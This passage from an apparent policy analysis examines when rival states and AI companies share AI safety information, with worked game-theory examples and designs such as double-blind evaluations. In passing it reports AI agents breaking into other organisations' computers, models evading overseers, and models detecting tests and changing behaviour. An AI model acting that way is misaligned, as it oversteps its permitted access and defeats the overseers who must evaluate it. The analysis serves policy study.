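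- punishment at home: a government, a court or political opponents penalise whoever shared.

Several of these incentives usually apply at once, and governments seldom explain which one mattered most. But some cases lack one of the incentives, which helps to test the others. OpenAI, for example, was not competing with Australia, so a wish to protect a lead can hardly explain why it took a month to report the Medicare break-in.

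### What a warning is worth

Every number in the following example is invented. An American laboratory finds a fault that could make a Chinese model cause an accident with effects in both countries. If Chinese engineers use a warning well, it saves the United States 2 billion dollars in expected harm. The probability of this is 0.6. Otherwise the Chinese side exploits the information, at a cost to the United States of 1.5 billion. The expected gain from the warning is:

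0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 billion dollars

The warning may also teach Chinese engineers something useful and so cost the United States part of its lead. If that part is worth 0.4 billion, the United States still does better by sending the warning. If it is worth 0.8 billion, the United States does better by keeping quiet. In general, a sender gains from sharing when:

pB − (1 − p)C > L

Here p is the probability that the rival uses the information well, B is the harm the sender avoids if it does, C is the harm to the sender if the rival exploits the information, and L is the value of the lost lead. The table changes one number at a time.

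| Change to the example | Expected gain before subtracting the lost lead (billion dollars) |
|---|---|
| none | 0.6 |
| probability of good use rises to 0.8 | 1.3 |
| probability of good use falls to 0.4 | −0.1 |
| harm avoided rises to 3 billion | 1.2 |
| harm avoided falls to 1 billion | 0 |
| cost of exploitation falls to 0.5 billion | 1.0 |
| cost of exploitation rises to 3 billion | 0 |

With no lead at stake, the warning is worth sending if the probability that the rival will use it well is above about 0.43. That threshold rises to 0.54 when a lead worth 0.4 billion is at stake. No official can estimate a rival's behaviour that precisely, so two sensible people could disagree about whether to send the same warning.

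The sender can also raise its expected gain by withholding technical detail. Suppose a bare warning, without the technical explanation, would save only 1.5 billion, but the United States would lose just 0.25 billion if China exploited it. Chinese engineers might find the warning harder to check, so the probability of good use falls to 0.5. The expected gain is then 0.5 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 0.25, or about 0.63 billion, slightly more than for the full warning, and the United States gives away less of its lead. The "tear line" in American terrorism warnings has the same purpose.

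### Losing the lead

So far the example counts only American gains and losses. A government that cares about relative gain also minds how much the rival benefits. Joseph Grieco, Duncan Snidal and Robert Powell were among the political scientists who argued around 1990 about how far this prevents cooperation. Grieco, who considered it a serious obstacle, expressed a state's satisfaction with an exchange as:

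U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k measures how much the state minds the difference. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the warning is worth 3 billion to China if its engineers use it well and 1.5 billion if they exploit it. China's expected gain is then 2.4 billion, against 0.6 billion for the United States. An American government with a k of 0.2 would still send the warning, since U is 0.24. With a k of 0.5, U is −0.3 and it would refuse, although the warning makes the United States safer. (L is left out here to avoid counting the lead twice.)

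Relative gains matter most between two states that already face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by refusing to cooperate whatever the other does. They matter less when several states are involved, because a rival may get the same help elsewhere. For example, the United States refused to help China with nuclear locks, but Hecker thought it possible that Russia had helped instead, in which case the refusal protected very little.

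Researchers disagree about whether AI development is a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is each state's best choice whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that it is not, because racing raises the risk of disaster and makes the opponent more likely to race too. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. In its model, a large enough advantage for the winner makes states race as if there were no risk, however large the shared catastrophe would be. Both arguments depend on how much governments value winning, which nobody has measured.

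Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) attributes the obstacle to cooperation more to a state's circumstances than to its preferences. A state has to worry about a rival's larger gain if the rival could later turn it into military force, but much less if war would do the rival too much harm to be worth fighting. This fits the Soviet case quite well, since a nuclear lock would not help the Soviet Union win a war.

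Other evidence that those in the lead withhold information to protect their position is mixed. It is strongest where the rival wanted a design or method, as with China's requests for help with nuclear locks, and in President Trump's reluctance to open American AI to China. Protecting a lead has little to do with whether rivals share terrorism warnings, and it cannot explain why OpenAI and Google were slow to disclose break-ins.

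A leader might also have a safety reason to stay ahead. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of technology races, a laggard that is only moderately hostile does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Helping it catch up could therefore make the danger arrive sooner. This is an argument against sharing what makes an AI model more capable, but it has little bearing on whether to share a warning that a safeguard is broken.

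### Losing a weapon

The wish to keep a weapon is the best documented of the seven reasons, because the American charter for deciding whether to disclose software flaws lists a flaw's value for spying and military operations as a factor. That value would add to L in the formula above.

EternalBlue fits this reason closely. The NSA had already lost control of its tools when it told Microsoft about the flaw. That loss made the flaw less useful to the agency and an attack on American computers more likely. A company has no comparable use for a flaw in another company's software, which may help explain why OpenAI warned JFrog so quickly.

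US officials sometimes disclose software flaws they had earlier decided to keep secret, as they did with ten in fiscal 2023. The evidence that China keeps flaws for its spies to use is weaker.

The AI equivalent of such a flaw is a jailbreak or a way to hijack an agent. An intelligence service that could secretly redirect a rival's AI agents would have good reason not to disclose the method, even if criminals might find it too.

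### Exposing a source, or too much else

Fear of exposing a source more often makes a warning vague than stops it from being sent. The FSB's tip about Tsarnaev and Anthropic's report on Chinese spying both gave the receiver some information but left out details that might have helped.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) analyses the same problem in arms control. States could save enormous sums by agreeing to limit weapons, and could prove they comply by admitting each other's inspectors. But an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. Coe and Vaynman call this the trade-off between transparency and security.

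They begin with a deal that one state can monitor only from outside, by means such as spies and satellites. The deal works if:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

The right side is the other state's temptation to cheat. λ is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, W is what the state could then expect from a conflict, V is what it would get if the deal collapsed, and k is now the cost of arming. The left side is the penalty for cheating. S is what the two states save by avoiding an arms race or a war, and δ is a number below one that discounts the future. The expression in square brackets is the chance that the cheating comes to light, either because the arming succeeds or because it fails and the state's rival detects the attempt. τ is the chance that the rival detects a failed attempt.

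With invented values of 0.1 for λ and 0.3 for τ, cheating is detected 37 per cent of the time. Inspectors who raised τ to 0.8 would increase this to 82 per cent, which makes cheating much less attractive. But they would also learn things that would help their own side in a war. If they learn enough, their government does better by breaking the deal and using what they learned. In some rivalries, therefore, a state can't safely accept any inspection thorough enough to convince the other side.

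Coe and Vaynman apply this to Iraq after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War, which together account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. They argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it expected the United States to use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it was hiding weapons. Between the wars, Britain feared that inspectors would discover its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period limited large warships, which spies could count without permission.

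Downloadable AI models are a little like those warships, because foreign testers can examine them without permission. A promise about these models would therefore be easier to check than one about models a company keeps on its own computers.

Governments can also limit what an inspector sees. The Open Skies Treaty, which Bucknall and colleagues cite as an example of rivals reducing uncertainty, allowed unarmed surveillance flights with agreed sensors of a fixed resolution. The observed country could inspect the aircraft before take-off or supply its own. The limits on sensors did not protect the treaty from worsening relations. It took effect in 2002, but the United States left in 2020 and Russia followed in 2021.

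Coe and Vaynman assume that a state may miss a rival's cheating but never wrongly concludes that an innocent rival has cheated. This assumption suits weapons better than AI incidents. The US–China channel exists largely because people fear mistaking an accident for an attack. A government under false suspicion has more reason to open its records than their model implies, although the records may still reveal too much.

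### Will the rival use the warning?

The worked example allows only for good use or exploitation, but a rival might also ignore the warning. If the probabilities were 0.4 for good use, 0.2 for no response and 0.4 for exploitation, the expected gain would fall from $0.6 billion to $0.2 billion. Even a small loss of its lead would then be enough to make a state withhold the warning.

The handling of the Tsarnaev tip and the Medicare email showed that there are good reasons for such doubt. Yet the United States warned Russia in 2017 and again in 2024, although relations had become much worse by then.

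Rivals may share short terrorism warnings because the sender gives up little by doing so, so even a modest chance of saving lives justifies it. The directive on the duty to warn also limits the sender's choice, because it lists no exception for a receiver who might not listen.

Doubt about whether the recipient will act is probably a bigger obstacle when acting takes months. A police force can arrest a bomber in a day, but a developer may need to retrain a model. American officials who sent Beijing a long technical report on a model's weaknesses might never learn whether anyone had fixed them.

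### Admitting fault and paying for it at home

The Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing* lists several reasons why companies keep attacks to themselves, including fear of breaking privacy or antitrust law and worry that sales or the share price will fall. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) cites a 2002 survey in which about 48 per cent of respondents said their company notified nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10 per cent said it notified one of the centres set up for sharing such information.

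OpenAI's delay in the Medicare case is consistent with these fears but does not prove them. Anthropic wrote to its first three victims within days, perhaps because OpenAI had just admitted to the attack on Hugging Face and hiding a similar case would have looked much worse.

A rival state can also use an admission of fault as propaganda. Chinese officials have reason to fear this after Bessent's remark about "predominantly Chinese" models, and American officials would likewise worry about Chinese state media.

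Punishment at home can stop an exchange even when both countries gain from it. In the worked example, the United States gains $0.6 billion on average, but the official who sends the warning receives none of it. If the Chinese side exploits the information, which happens four times in ten, a congressional committee will want to know who sent it. If the official stays silent and an accident follows, people may never learn that a warning was possible. A cautious official would therefore keep quiet. The formal models leave this out because they treat each state as a single decision-maker.

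The cases strongly support this reason, among them the Cox Report scandal, Alibaba Cloud's penalty after Log4Shell and the suspension of Anthropic's two models in June 2026. The Chinese general who wanted a letter saying that the laboratory exchange had been legal was presumably thinking of critics in Beijing, since the Americans did not need convincing.

Punishment can also encourage reporting, because a company that fears blame has a reason to report if the law penalises silence. But the AI laws of 2026 do not penalise a company for failing to warn a foreign victim.

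### Free-riding

The companies that Gordon and colleagues had in mind were banks, telephone companies and others that run important computer systems. In their model, each of two firms chooses how much to spend on security, x, and what share of its security knowledge to pass on, θ. Firm 1 tries to minimise:

P(x₁, θ₂x₂)L₁ + x₁

P is the probability that someone breaks into firm 1's systems, and L₁ is now the firm's loss if they do. Firm 1 is safer if it spends more itself, or if firm 2 spends more and shares what it learns.

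In the simplest version, shared knowledge is a perfect substitute for a firm's own spending. Suppose each firm would spend 10 million dollars if neither shared (these figures are invented too). If both share half their knowledge, each needs to spend only about 6.7 million to be just as safe, because it receives the equivalent of 3.3 million from the other. But if firm 1 stops sharing, firm 2 must spend 10 million again. Firm 2 still shares half its knowledge, so firm 1 now needs to spend only 5 million. Firm 2 gains nothing by continuing to share, and if it stops as well, both are back at 10 million.

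Gordon and colleagues conclude that, without some added reward or penalty, neither firm will share anything. A firm that shares keeps its knowledge, but it loses because the receiver then does less research of its own and has less to send back. Sharing can even make a firm slightly less safe, if the firm cuts its own spending by more than the shared knowledge makes up for. The firm is still better off overall, because the money it saves is worth more than the added risk.

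One proposed remedy is to charge each member for the losses that other members suffer and pay each a fixed subsidy in return. A member would then care about the others' security as much as its own. The scheme would need an organisation that could verify the losses and collect the money, and it is hard to imagine Washington and Beijing accepting one.

Gordon and colleagues deliberately left out the possibility that one firm profits when the other suffers a break-in, to focus on less obvious obstacles. They note that such profits would be a further reason to withhold information. This omission is serious for rival states, because an intelligence service may want the other country's computers to stay insecure.

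The cases suggest that free-riding is a minor problem for warnings and a larger one for expensive work. The FSB left the FBI's questions about Tsarnaev unanswered, but the United States still warned Russia six years later, since doing so took little effort. The Virology Capabilities Test took dozens of experts to write, and its users include companies that helped pay for it through the Frontier Model Forum.

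Public benchmarks are an exception. Shanghai AI Lab uses Western tests without paying for them, yet Western researchers keep publishing more because they want other scientists to use and cite their work. The model doesn't account for this kind of reward, which makes a Chinese user a benefit to them rather than a free-rider.

### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a different argument for secrecy, that it might make everyone safer. In the paper's model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

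A team values winning safely at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's safe win at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for the team as a disaster. When μ is high, the teams' abilities vary a lot, so cutting corners on safety matters less to the result.

Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations: no team knows any team's capability, even its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster in a race between two teams.

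| Enmity and spread of capability | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0 per cent | 33 per cent | 42 per cent |
| e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50 per cent | 78 per cent | 67 per cent |

In both rows, the risk is lowest when teams do not know where they stand, because they cannot tell whether cutting corners would be worth the risk. When each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams cut corners, so the winner is reckless only if all the teams are weak. When every team knows every team's capability, the leader cuts corners if the second team is close behind. The leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If e is 1 and the lead is 0.3, the leader accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

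The second row shows that openness between rivals can be safer than secrecy. If enmity is moderate and capability matters little, the race is safer when the teams know each other's position than when each knows only its own. This comparison matters more than those with complete ignorance, which is hardly an option for real governments.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, make the race less predictable. In the earlier model the best team always wins, but here a weaker one may be lucky. The chance that state i beats state j is:

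e^(m·kᵢ) / (e^(m·kᵢ) + e^(m·kⱼ))

In this formula, e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), k is a state's capability minus its safety, and m is the decisiveness of the race. A state whose k is 0.5 higher than its rival's wins about 62 per cent of the time when m is 1 and more than 99 per cent of the time when m is 10. A decisive race therefore tempts both states to reduce safety, because even a small lead almost guarantees a win.

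Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is usually safer than private knowledge, because a state that learns it is far behind has less reason to take risks. But private knowledge is safer in very decisive races between hostile states. In the setting they simulate in most detail, the switch occurs when m, the measure of how decisive the race is, rises above 6.

The historical examples in Emery-Xu and colleagues' paper illustrate both dangers. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders boasted about their missiles without showing them, and the US Air Force believed it was far behind. In 1961 the Americans discovered that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles to their 40. Honest Soviet figures might have slowed the American build-up. The launch of Sputnik in 1957, by contrast, drew the United States into a space race by showing that it was only slightly behind.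 But the paper offers only one example for each of its four combinations of secrecy and the gap between rivals, and a critic could easily choose others.

These models are about knowledge of capabilities, so they do not show that it is dangerous to tell a rival about a jailbreak or an accident. They apply much better to CAISI's estimates of how many months Chinese models are behind. Publishing such figures could push both countries to cut corners if the race is close and decisive, but it could calm the race if Chinese developers are further behind or luck still matters a great deal. Neither government knows which is true, and Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to rise as a technology matures.

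An incident report can reveal what an unreleased AI system can do. There are commercial and military reasons to leave that information out, and models of AI races add a safety reason.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's carelessness, as well as the winner's, can cause a disaster. Each state then benefits less from its own caution and takes less care, so the danger rises. This is closer to AI in 2026, when agents from at least four companies had broken into other organisations' computers while the race was still undecided. Both sides would gain if safety became easier for the laggard, but none of these models includes a safety method that one side could give to the other. They also take secrecy or openness as given. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that racing is likely to promote secrecy, and Emery-Xu and colleagues leave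 the question of when states would choose to disclose for later research.

*The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. Civilian nuclear help under the Non-Proliferation Treaty is a rough precedent. Whether such a pact can hold depends on how far the laggard is behind the leader, and China is an unlikely candidate at present because it is trying to catch up.

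### The cases side by side

The side that shared was ahead in most of the technology cases in the table below, so a lead does not by itself prevent sharing. But the list is biased, because leaders have more to share and the public seldom hears about exchanges that governments quietly refused.

How much the sender gives up is also a poor guide to how long an exchange lasts. The United States gave up little by teaching Chinese specialists to guard nuclear material, yet the weapons laboratories' involvement ended in a scandal. Microsoft suspected leaks from its early-warning programme more than once, but it kept Chinese firms in the programme and gave them less information.

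The more durable arrangements tend to serve the sender's own users, or to follow a written rule that spares officials from defending each decision. The Chinese members of Microsoft's program protect Windows customers, and the American duty to warn remains in force under each new president unless someone changes it. The 2015 cyber agreement depended on the threat of sanctions and faded within a few years. The 1988 nuclear test experiment also began as a bargain between leaders, but the cooperation lasted because the two governments wrote the experiment's methods into a treaty and the scientists kept working together.

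| Case | What was shared | Who led | Cost to the sender | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear locks, 1962 | a general description | United States | very little | a single disclosure |
| Nuclear test measurements, 1988 | yields and access to test sites | roughly equal | foreign experts near a test, an embarrassing result | yes, through the 1990 protocols |
| US–China nuclear laboratories, 1990s | ways to guard nuclear material | United States | little technically, a scandal at home | until 1999, civilian work for longer |
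| Russian tip on Tsarnaev, 2011 | allegations and contact details | no technology race | little | no reply to FBI questions before the bombing |
| American terrorism warnings, 2017–2024 | plots and possible targets | no technology race | some risk to sources, false accusations | yes, case by case |
| US–Russia cyber links, 2013 | accusations and technical details, in 2016 | unclear | showed what Americans had detected | little known after 2016 |
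| US–China cyber agreement, 2015 | a promise to answer requests about hacking | United States | little | faded after 2017 |
| American disclosure of software flaws | flaws, to the software's maker | United States | a way of spying | yes |
| Microsoft's early warnings, from 2008 | flaws, before the patch | Microsoft | suspected leaks | yes, with less for Chinese firms since 2025 |
| Frontier Model Forum, from 2025 | jailbreaks, threats, some capabilities | American companies close together | some commercial knowledge | yes, among members |
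| Public safety benchmarks | test questions and methods | mostly Western researchers | questions lose value | yes |
| CAISI reports on Chinese models, from 2025 | scores and weaknesses | United States | little, since private questions stay private | yes |
| OpenAI's notice to Australia, 2026 | the flaw and what the agent had read | OpenAI | an apology and possible prosecution | yes, with a faster notice in the next known case |
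| US–China incident channel, 2026 | no known notices by early December | United States | none yet | too early to tell |

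## Which AI safety information could be shared at acceptable risk

Governments do not have to accept or refuse cooperation on AI safety as a whole, because a rival can learn far more from some of this work than from the rest. In 2025 Bucknall and colleagues tried to sort technical safety work by how much a country would risk by doing it with a rival. They considered four risks:

- advancing AI in general: some safety techniques also make models more useful, as happened when developers began training models on people's ratings of their answers;
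- advancing the rival in particular: a country that is behind may use the results, or the access that comes with joint work, to catch up;
- exposing other secrets: researchers who study how AI might attack a country's networks may need to know where those networks are weak;
- opening a way to do harm: a partner could hide a backdoor in shared software or misuse shared computers.

### Four risks in four areas of work

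Bucknall and colleagues rated each risk for verification, protocols, infrastructure and evaluations.

| Area | Advances AI in general | Advances the rival | Exposes other secrets | Opens a way to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | minimal | minimal | minimal to moderate | minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | minimal | minimal | minimal | minimal |
| Infrastructure | minimal to moderate | minimal to moderate | moderate | moderate |
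| Evaluations | minimal to moderate | minimal to moderate | moderate | minimal to moderate |

Protocols are written procedures and best practices, such as a company's safety framework or a common definition of an AI incident. They got the lowest risk ratings because they mostly record what both sides already know, and neither side needs access to the other's models to write them. Two governments can also adopt the same protocol separately. The remaining risk is mainly political, since countries sometimes use international standards to favour their own companies. The risk also depends on how detailed a protocol is. Rivals could agree on a general standard for protecting model weights, for example, but each would want to keep its own security measures confidential.

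Verification here means checking a claim someone has already made, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model. Both sides know the claim, so the check need not reveal much else about the model. But an inspector in a data centre may see what hardware it contains and how guards protect it. A partner could also build a hidden flaw into the checking method and later use the flaw to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such methods in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws in them.

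Their low rating is for research on verification, which is easier to accept than verification itself. American and Chinese engineers could design a method together, but either government could still refuse to let the other's inspectors use it. Inspections would face the same problem that Coe and Vaynman describe in arms control, where inspectors learn too much.

The single rating for infrastructure covers very different things. Sharing testing software such as Britain's Inspect reveals little. A shared computing centre for safety research would be much riskier, because a partner could use its machines to develop dangerous models, although the other users might notice.

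Some parts of evaluations are also safer to share than others. Rivals could safely work together on making tests more reliable, for instance by detecting whether a model has trained on the questions. They could compare statistical methods, which the American institute CAISI already publishes, and use the same software. They could also test models for false or biased answers in several languages, since each side needs the other's speakers for this. Elicitation methods are sensitive because they can improve the receiver's own models, and questions about weapons or hacking are sensitive because they contain specialist knowledge. Joint tests on an unreleased model are also sensitive because they give the partner access to the model.

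These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements. Verification and evaluations differ by only half a step in three columns and not at all in the fourth, so another panel could easily reverse some of the order. None of the 22 researchers lists a Chinese institution, and Chinese officials might worry more about verification because it could bring American inspectors into their data centres. Bucknall and colleagues also left the benefits of cooperation for later research. A government deciding whether to share would need to estimate those benefits, since a moderate risk may be worth taking to prevent an epidemic but not to make minor improvements to a standard.

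### What experts can discuss without leaking secrets

Track II dialogues are unofficial meetings between experts who do not speak for their governments. Track 1.5 dialogues also include some officials. Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise, counts 12 Track II dialogues on AI between China and the West, according to ChinaTalk. In *Topics for track IIs*, Guest and Williams (2024) asked what participants could usefully discuss without helping a rival.

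They worry that sharing could reveal how to build more dangerous systems, or how advanced a country's systems already are when its government wants to keep that quiet. Their safer topics include how developers assess a model before release, what each country has learned from regulating AI, which "red lines" no developer should cross, and how to keep dangerous models from spreading to other countries. All of these are fairly safe as long as participants avoid unpublished technical details and unpublished facts about what their models can do.

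That condition can be difficult to meet because the choice of subject can itself reveal information. If a delegate mentions that a company has started testing for a particular danger, the other side may infer that the company's newest model has become dangerous in that way. If one delegation talks mostly about cyberattacks, the other may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that the first country's models have become better at hacking. The minimal risk that Bucknall and colleagues assign to protocols therefore depends on who raises which subject and when. Organisers could reduce the problem by agreeing on a standard list of dangers and covering all of it at every meeting.

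Guest and Williams also name some technical research that seems unlikely to make a rival's models much more useful. This includes work on keeping AI systems safe when they interact with one another, preventing them from seeking power, and detecting unusual behaviour. Sharing ways to stop misuse is more awkward because the two countries define misuse differently. China requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", so a filter that American engineers designed to block help with weapons might also let a Chinese company block political criticism.

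Guest and Williams distinguish an AI system's offensive abilities, such as knowing how to build a biological weapon, from its evasive abilities, which would help it escape human control. They consider tests for evasive abilities safer to share. Tests for offensive abilities often depend on elicitation methods, which a rival could use to build a weapon. It is harder to see how a rival could attack another country with a model that escapes the rival's own control.

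This distinction looks weaker than it did in 2024. Guest and Williams already noted that tests of whether a model can copy itself to another computer might help anyone build better agents. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face showed evasive abilities that would also be useful to a human spy. Experts could still discuss how to recognise a model that is evading its overseers, but a detailed test of whether a model can break out of a secure network is also a test of its hacking ability.

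### What scientists from both countries have endorsed

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have brought together leading scientists from China and the West since 2023. Participants include the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. In the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from their third meeting in Venice in September 2024, they called on states to support AI safety institutes, prepare for emergencies, adopt a "safety assurance framework" and encourage research into independent verification. The assurance framework, which is a protocol, and the verification research both fit areas that Bucknall and colleagues rate as easier.

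*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* draws on a wider group of more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, who took part as individuals. Its first example of an area of mutual interest is carefully defined risk thresholds, the levels of danger at which a developer must act. It suggests that companies and governments may want to share these even with competitors. It also recommends shared reporting of serious cyber incidents that involve AI.

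The Singapore report goes further than Bucknall and colleagues on one point, calling better tests of dangerous abilities "an area of shared global interest" that may be urgent within months. The two positions are compatible if the shared interest is in everybody having good tests, since each country could write its own biology questions to a common standard of quality and keep them secret.

The agreement between these documents is weaker evidence than it appears, because many of the same people worked on them. Bucknall and at least four of his colleagues contributed to the Singapore report, and one of the four, Bengio, also takes part in IDAIS. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* instead looks for common ground in more than 40 policy and company documents from the two countries, setting aside subjects that are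 too sensitive or tied to existing disputes. This is a better guide to what governments and companies will publicly endorse, though endorsing something in a policy document is easier than sending a rival real data.

Who attends unofficial meetings also limits what the meetings can achieve. China-US Focus found that most participants in recent Track II dialogues on AI were foreign policy and military specialists, and few came from industry. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) recommends including more scientists and engineers. They would probably be better at judging whether a proposed definition or test is workable, but they also know more secrets.

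### Designs for sharing without trust

Several designs could reduce what a sender gives away or how much it must trust the receiver. The table shows what each would need and the closest anyone has come to trying it.

| Design | What it needs | Closest trial |
|---|---|---|
| Warning without sources | a short standard form and a named office on each side | American terrorism warnings to Russia |
| Agreed incident thresholds | one definition of a reportable incident, and reporting duties at home | national and state laws, but nothing yet between the United States and China |
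| Release after a fix | a deadline, and a way to update the affected models | routine for software flaws |
| Neutral host | computers and staff that both sides trust, and permission to move the models | joint tests of downloadable models, partly led by Singapore |
| Double-blind test | secure hardware and test code that both sides approve | a test of a Google model in 2026 |

Governments could warn each other about AI threats without revealing their sources, much as they do with terrorism. Suppose an American company notices a gang using a jailbreak that also works on Chinese models. The US government could tell Beijing what the gang was asking the model for and when, without revealing how the company detected it. Chinese companies could then search their own records. If they found nothing, however, they would not know whether the warning was false or they had missed the gang.

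The sender could make such a warning a little more credible with a cryptographic hash, as Anthropic did for flaws it had not yet disclosed. The sender would include a hash of its full report with the warning, then release the report once the source no longer needed protection. The hash would show only that the report had not changed since the warning, not that it was true, but after several warnings the receiver would have some idea of how reliable the sender was.

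Countries first need to agree on which incidents to report. Bucknall and colleagues say that a protocol should specify what information to share, with whom, and how large an incident must be before it is reported. Each country could then keep its own reporting system and still produce notices that the other understands. The threshold would reveal least if it depended on effects the victim might discover anyway, such as an AI agent gaining access to a computer in the other country, whereas a threshold based on what a model can do would force the sender to disclose its progress. Officials could test a draft definition on invented cases to see whether both sides would report the same ones.

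Laboratories could disclose jailbreaks after a delay, as is common practice for software flaws. A laboratory that found a jailbreak affecting its own model and a rival's would repair its own model first, then send the rival the exact prompt, and publish only after an agreed time. Repairing its own model first protects the sender but leaves the rival's users exposed in the meantime. The usual 90 days for software is probably too long, because users can find a jailbreak by accident and a company can update an online model for everyone at once.

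Delaying publication of a jailbreak prompt so that developers can repair their models first works badly for downloadable models, because old copies stay unrepaired and publishing the prompt never becomes harmless. Chinese developers have many downloadable models, so the delay would protect them less than it would protect American companies that run their models online. American and Chinese developers are not publicly known to have handled a jailbreak this way.

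A neutral host would run the same tests on both countries' models. Singapore is an obvious candidate, since it has led joint tests and hosts the conference that produced the Singapore Consensus. But it also belongs to the international testing network that China has not joined, so Beijing might not accept it as neutral. The host would also hold the models' weights, which are extremely valuable. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) puts the cost of training the most advanced models on the order of tens of millions of dollars, and a thief who took the weights would avoid that cost. A single break-in could expose both countries' models, and American export controls might prevent an American company from sending its weights to the host.

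The host could instead test each model through the developer's online service. The developer would keep the weights but could read the test questions.

### Hiding the questions and the model from each other

A double-blind test deals with both problems. The developer can't see the questions, and the tester can't see the model's weights. It relies on a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner should not be able to read. The test runs in four steps:

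1. The developer and the tester both approve the program that will run the test.
2. The enclave produces a certificate showing that it runs only that program.
3. The developer loads the model and the tester loads the questions, both in encrypted form.
4. The program puts the questions to the model and returns the results to the tester.

The British institute and Anthropic tried this in 2024 with OpenMined, which develops privacy software. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) explains that they used GPT-2, an old public model, and a public set of biology questions, so the trial put no real secrets at risk. Once the model and questions were in place, the test took less than two hours. Anthropic could read the test code but not the questions. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes the trial as small and says such methods had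 not yet been shown to be feasible in practice.

A more realistic trial followed in 2026 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights are secret. According to *Double Blind Evals* (2026), the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and MLCommons tested it with private prompts from the AILuminate benchmark. Singapore's AI safety institute separately used its own private prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the testers could not see the weights and that Google could see neither the prompts nor the answers.

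This is good evidence that the method works between organisations that want it to, but rivals would be a much harder case. The model was one of Google's smaller and older ones, and the prompts were about everyday harms, so a leak would have done limited damage. The enclave used NVIDIA chips and ran on Google's own cloud service. Google DeepMind (2026) says that cryptographic evidence confirms both sides' secrets stayed private, but a Chinese institute would have to trust that an American chip maker and an American cloud company had left no way to access its secrets. American officials would have the same doubt about Chinese hardware. The two sides might accept a third country's data centre, but they would still need a chip that both trusted.

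Because a double-blind test hides the questions, the developer also can't watch for suspicious prompts as it normally would. A rival could therefore use the test to collect answers for distillation or to look for jailbreaks. Limiting the number of questions would help only partly, because even a few thousand well-chosen answers can improve another model. The program could return only the final score, but then the tester couldn't check whether the program had marked the answers correctly. That would probably be acceptable for a first test between rivals, particularly if the tester had practised the marking on a public model beforehand.

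### Confirming a rival's results

A government will want to verify a test score it receives from a rival. If the model is downloadable, the government can rerun the test, as CAISI did with one of DeepSeek's published results.

A closed model needs something like a verifiable audit, which proves to outsiders that a reported result is accurate without revealing the model. An enclave's certificate provides part of this proof by showing which program produced the score. To show that customers are using the tested model, the developer could publish a hash of the model's weights and later prove that the developer's service runs the same weights.

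Methods for checking larger promises are less advanced. The Singapore report expresses hope that mechanisms built into chips will let companies or even states prove that they are keeping commitments without exposing secrets. Bucknall and colleagues say this work is at an early stage and that the chips would need either backup checks, such as inspecting some shipments, or protection against physical tampering. Researchers can prove mathematically that some software meets its specification, but they cannot yet do this for large language models.

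Even an honestly reported score can mislead, because some models can tell when they are being tested and change their behaviour. The Singapore report notes this problem, and it led Apollo Research, which tests AI models, to conclude that its tests of Claude 4.6 could not give reliable evidence of the model's real goals. A more skilful attacker may also get worse behaviour from a model than testers did. A government should therefore give less weight to a rival's honest report that its model passed than to a report that it failed.

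### Two objections from sceptics

A rival may collect information and return none. The designs above limit how much it can collect, and the two sides can also exchange information in small steps, each sending its next item only after receiving one from the other. A side that stopped sending would then gain at most one item. This works for test methods and best practices, which both sides already have. It works less well for incidents, because the two sides do not have equal numbers of accidents, so a country that sends few notices may be hiding accidents or may have had few. But a country benefits from sending incident notices even if it receives none, since a notice may stop the rival from mistaking an accident for an attack.

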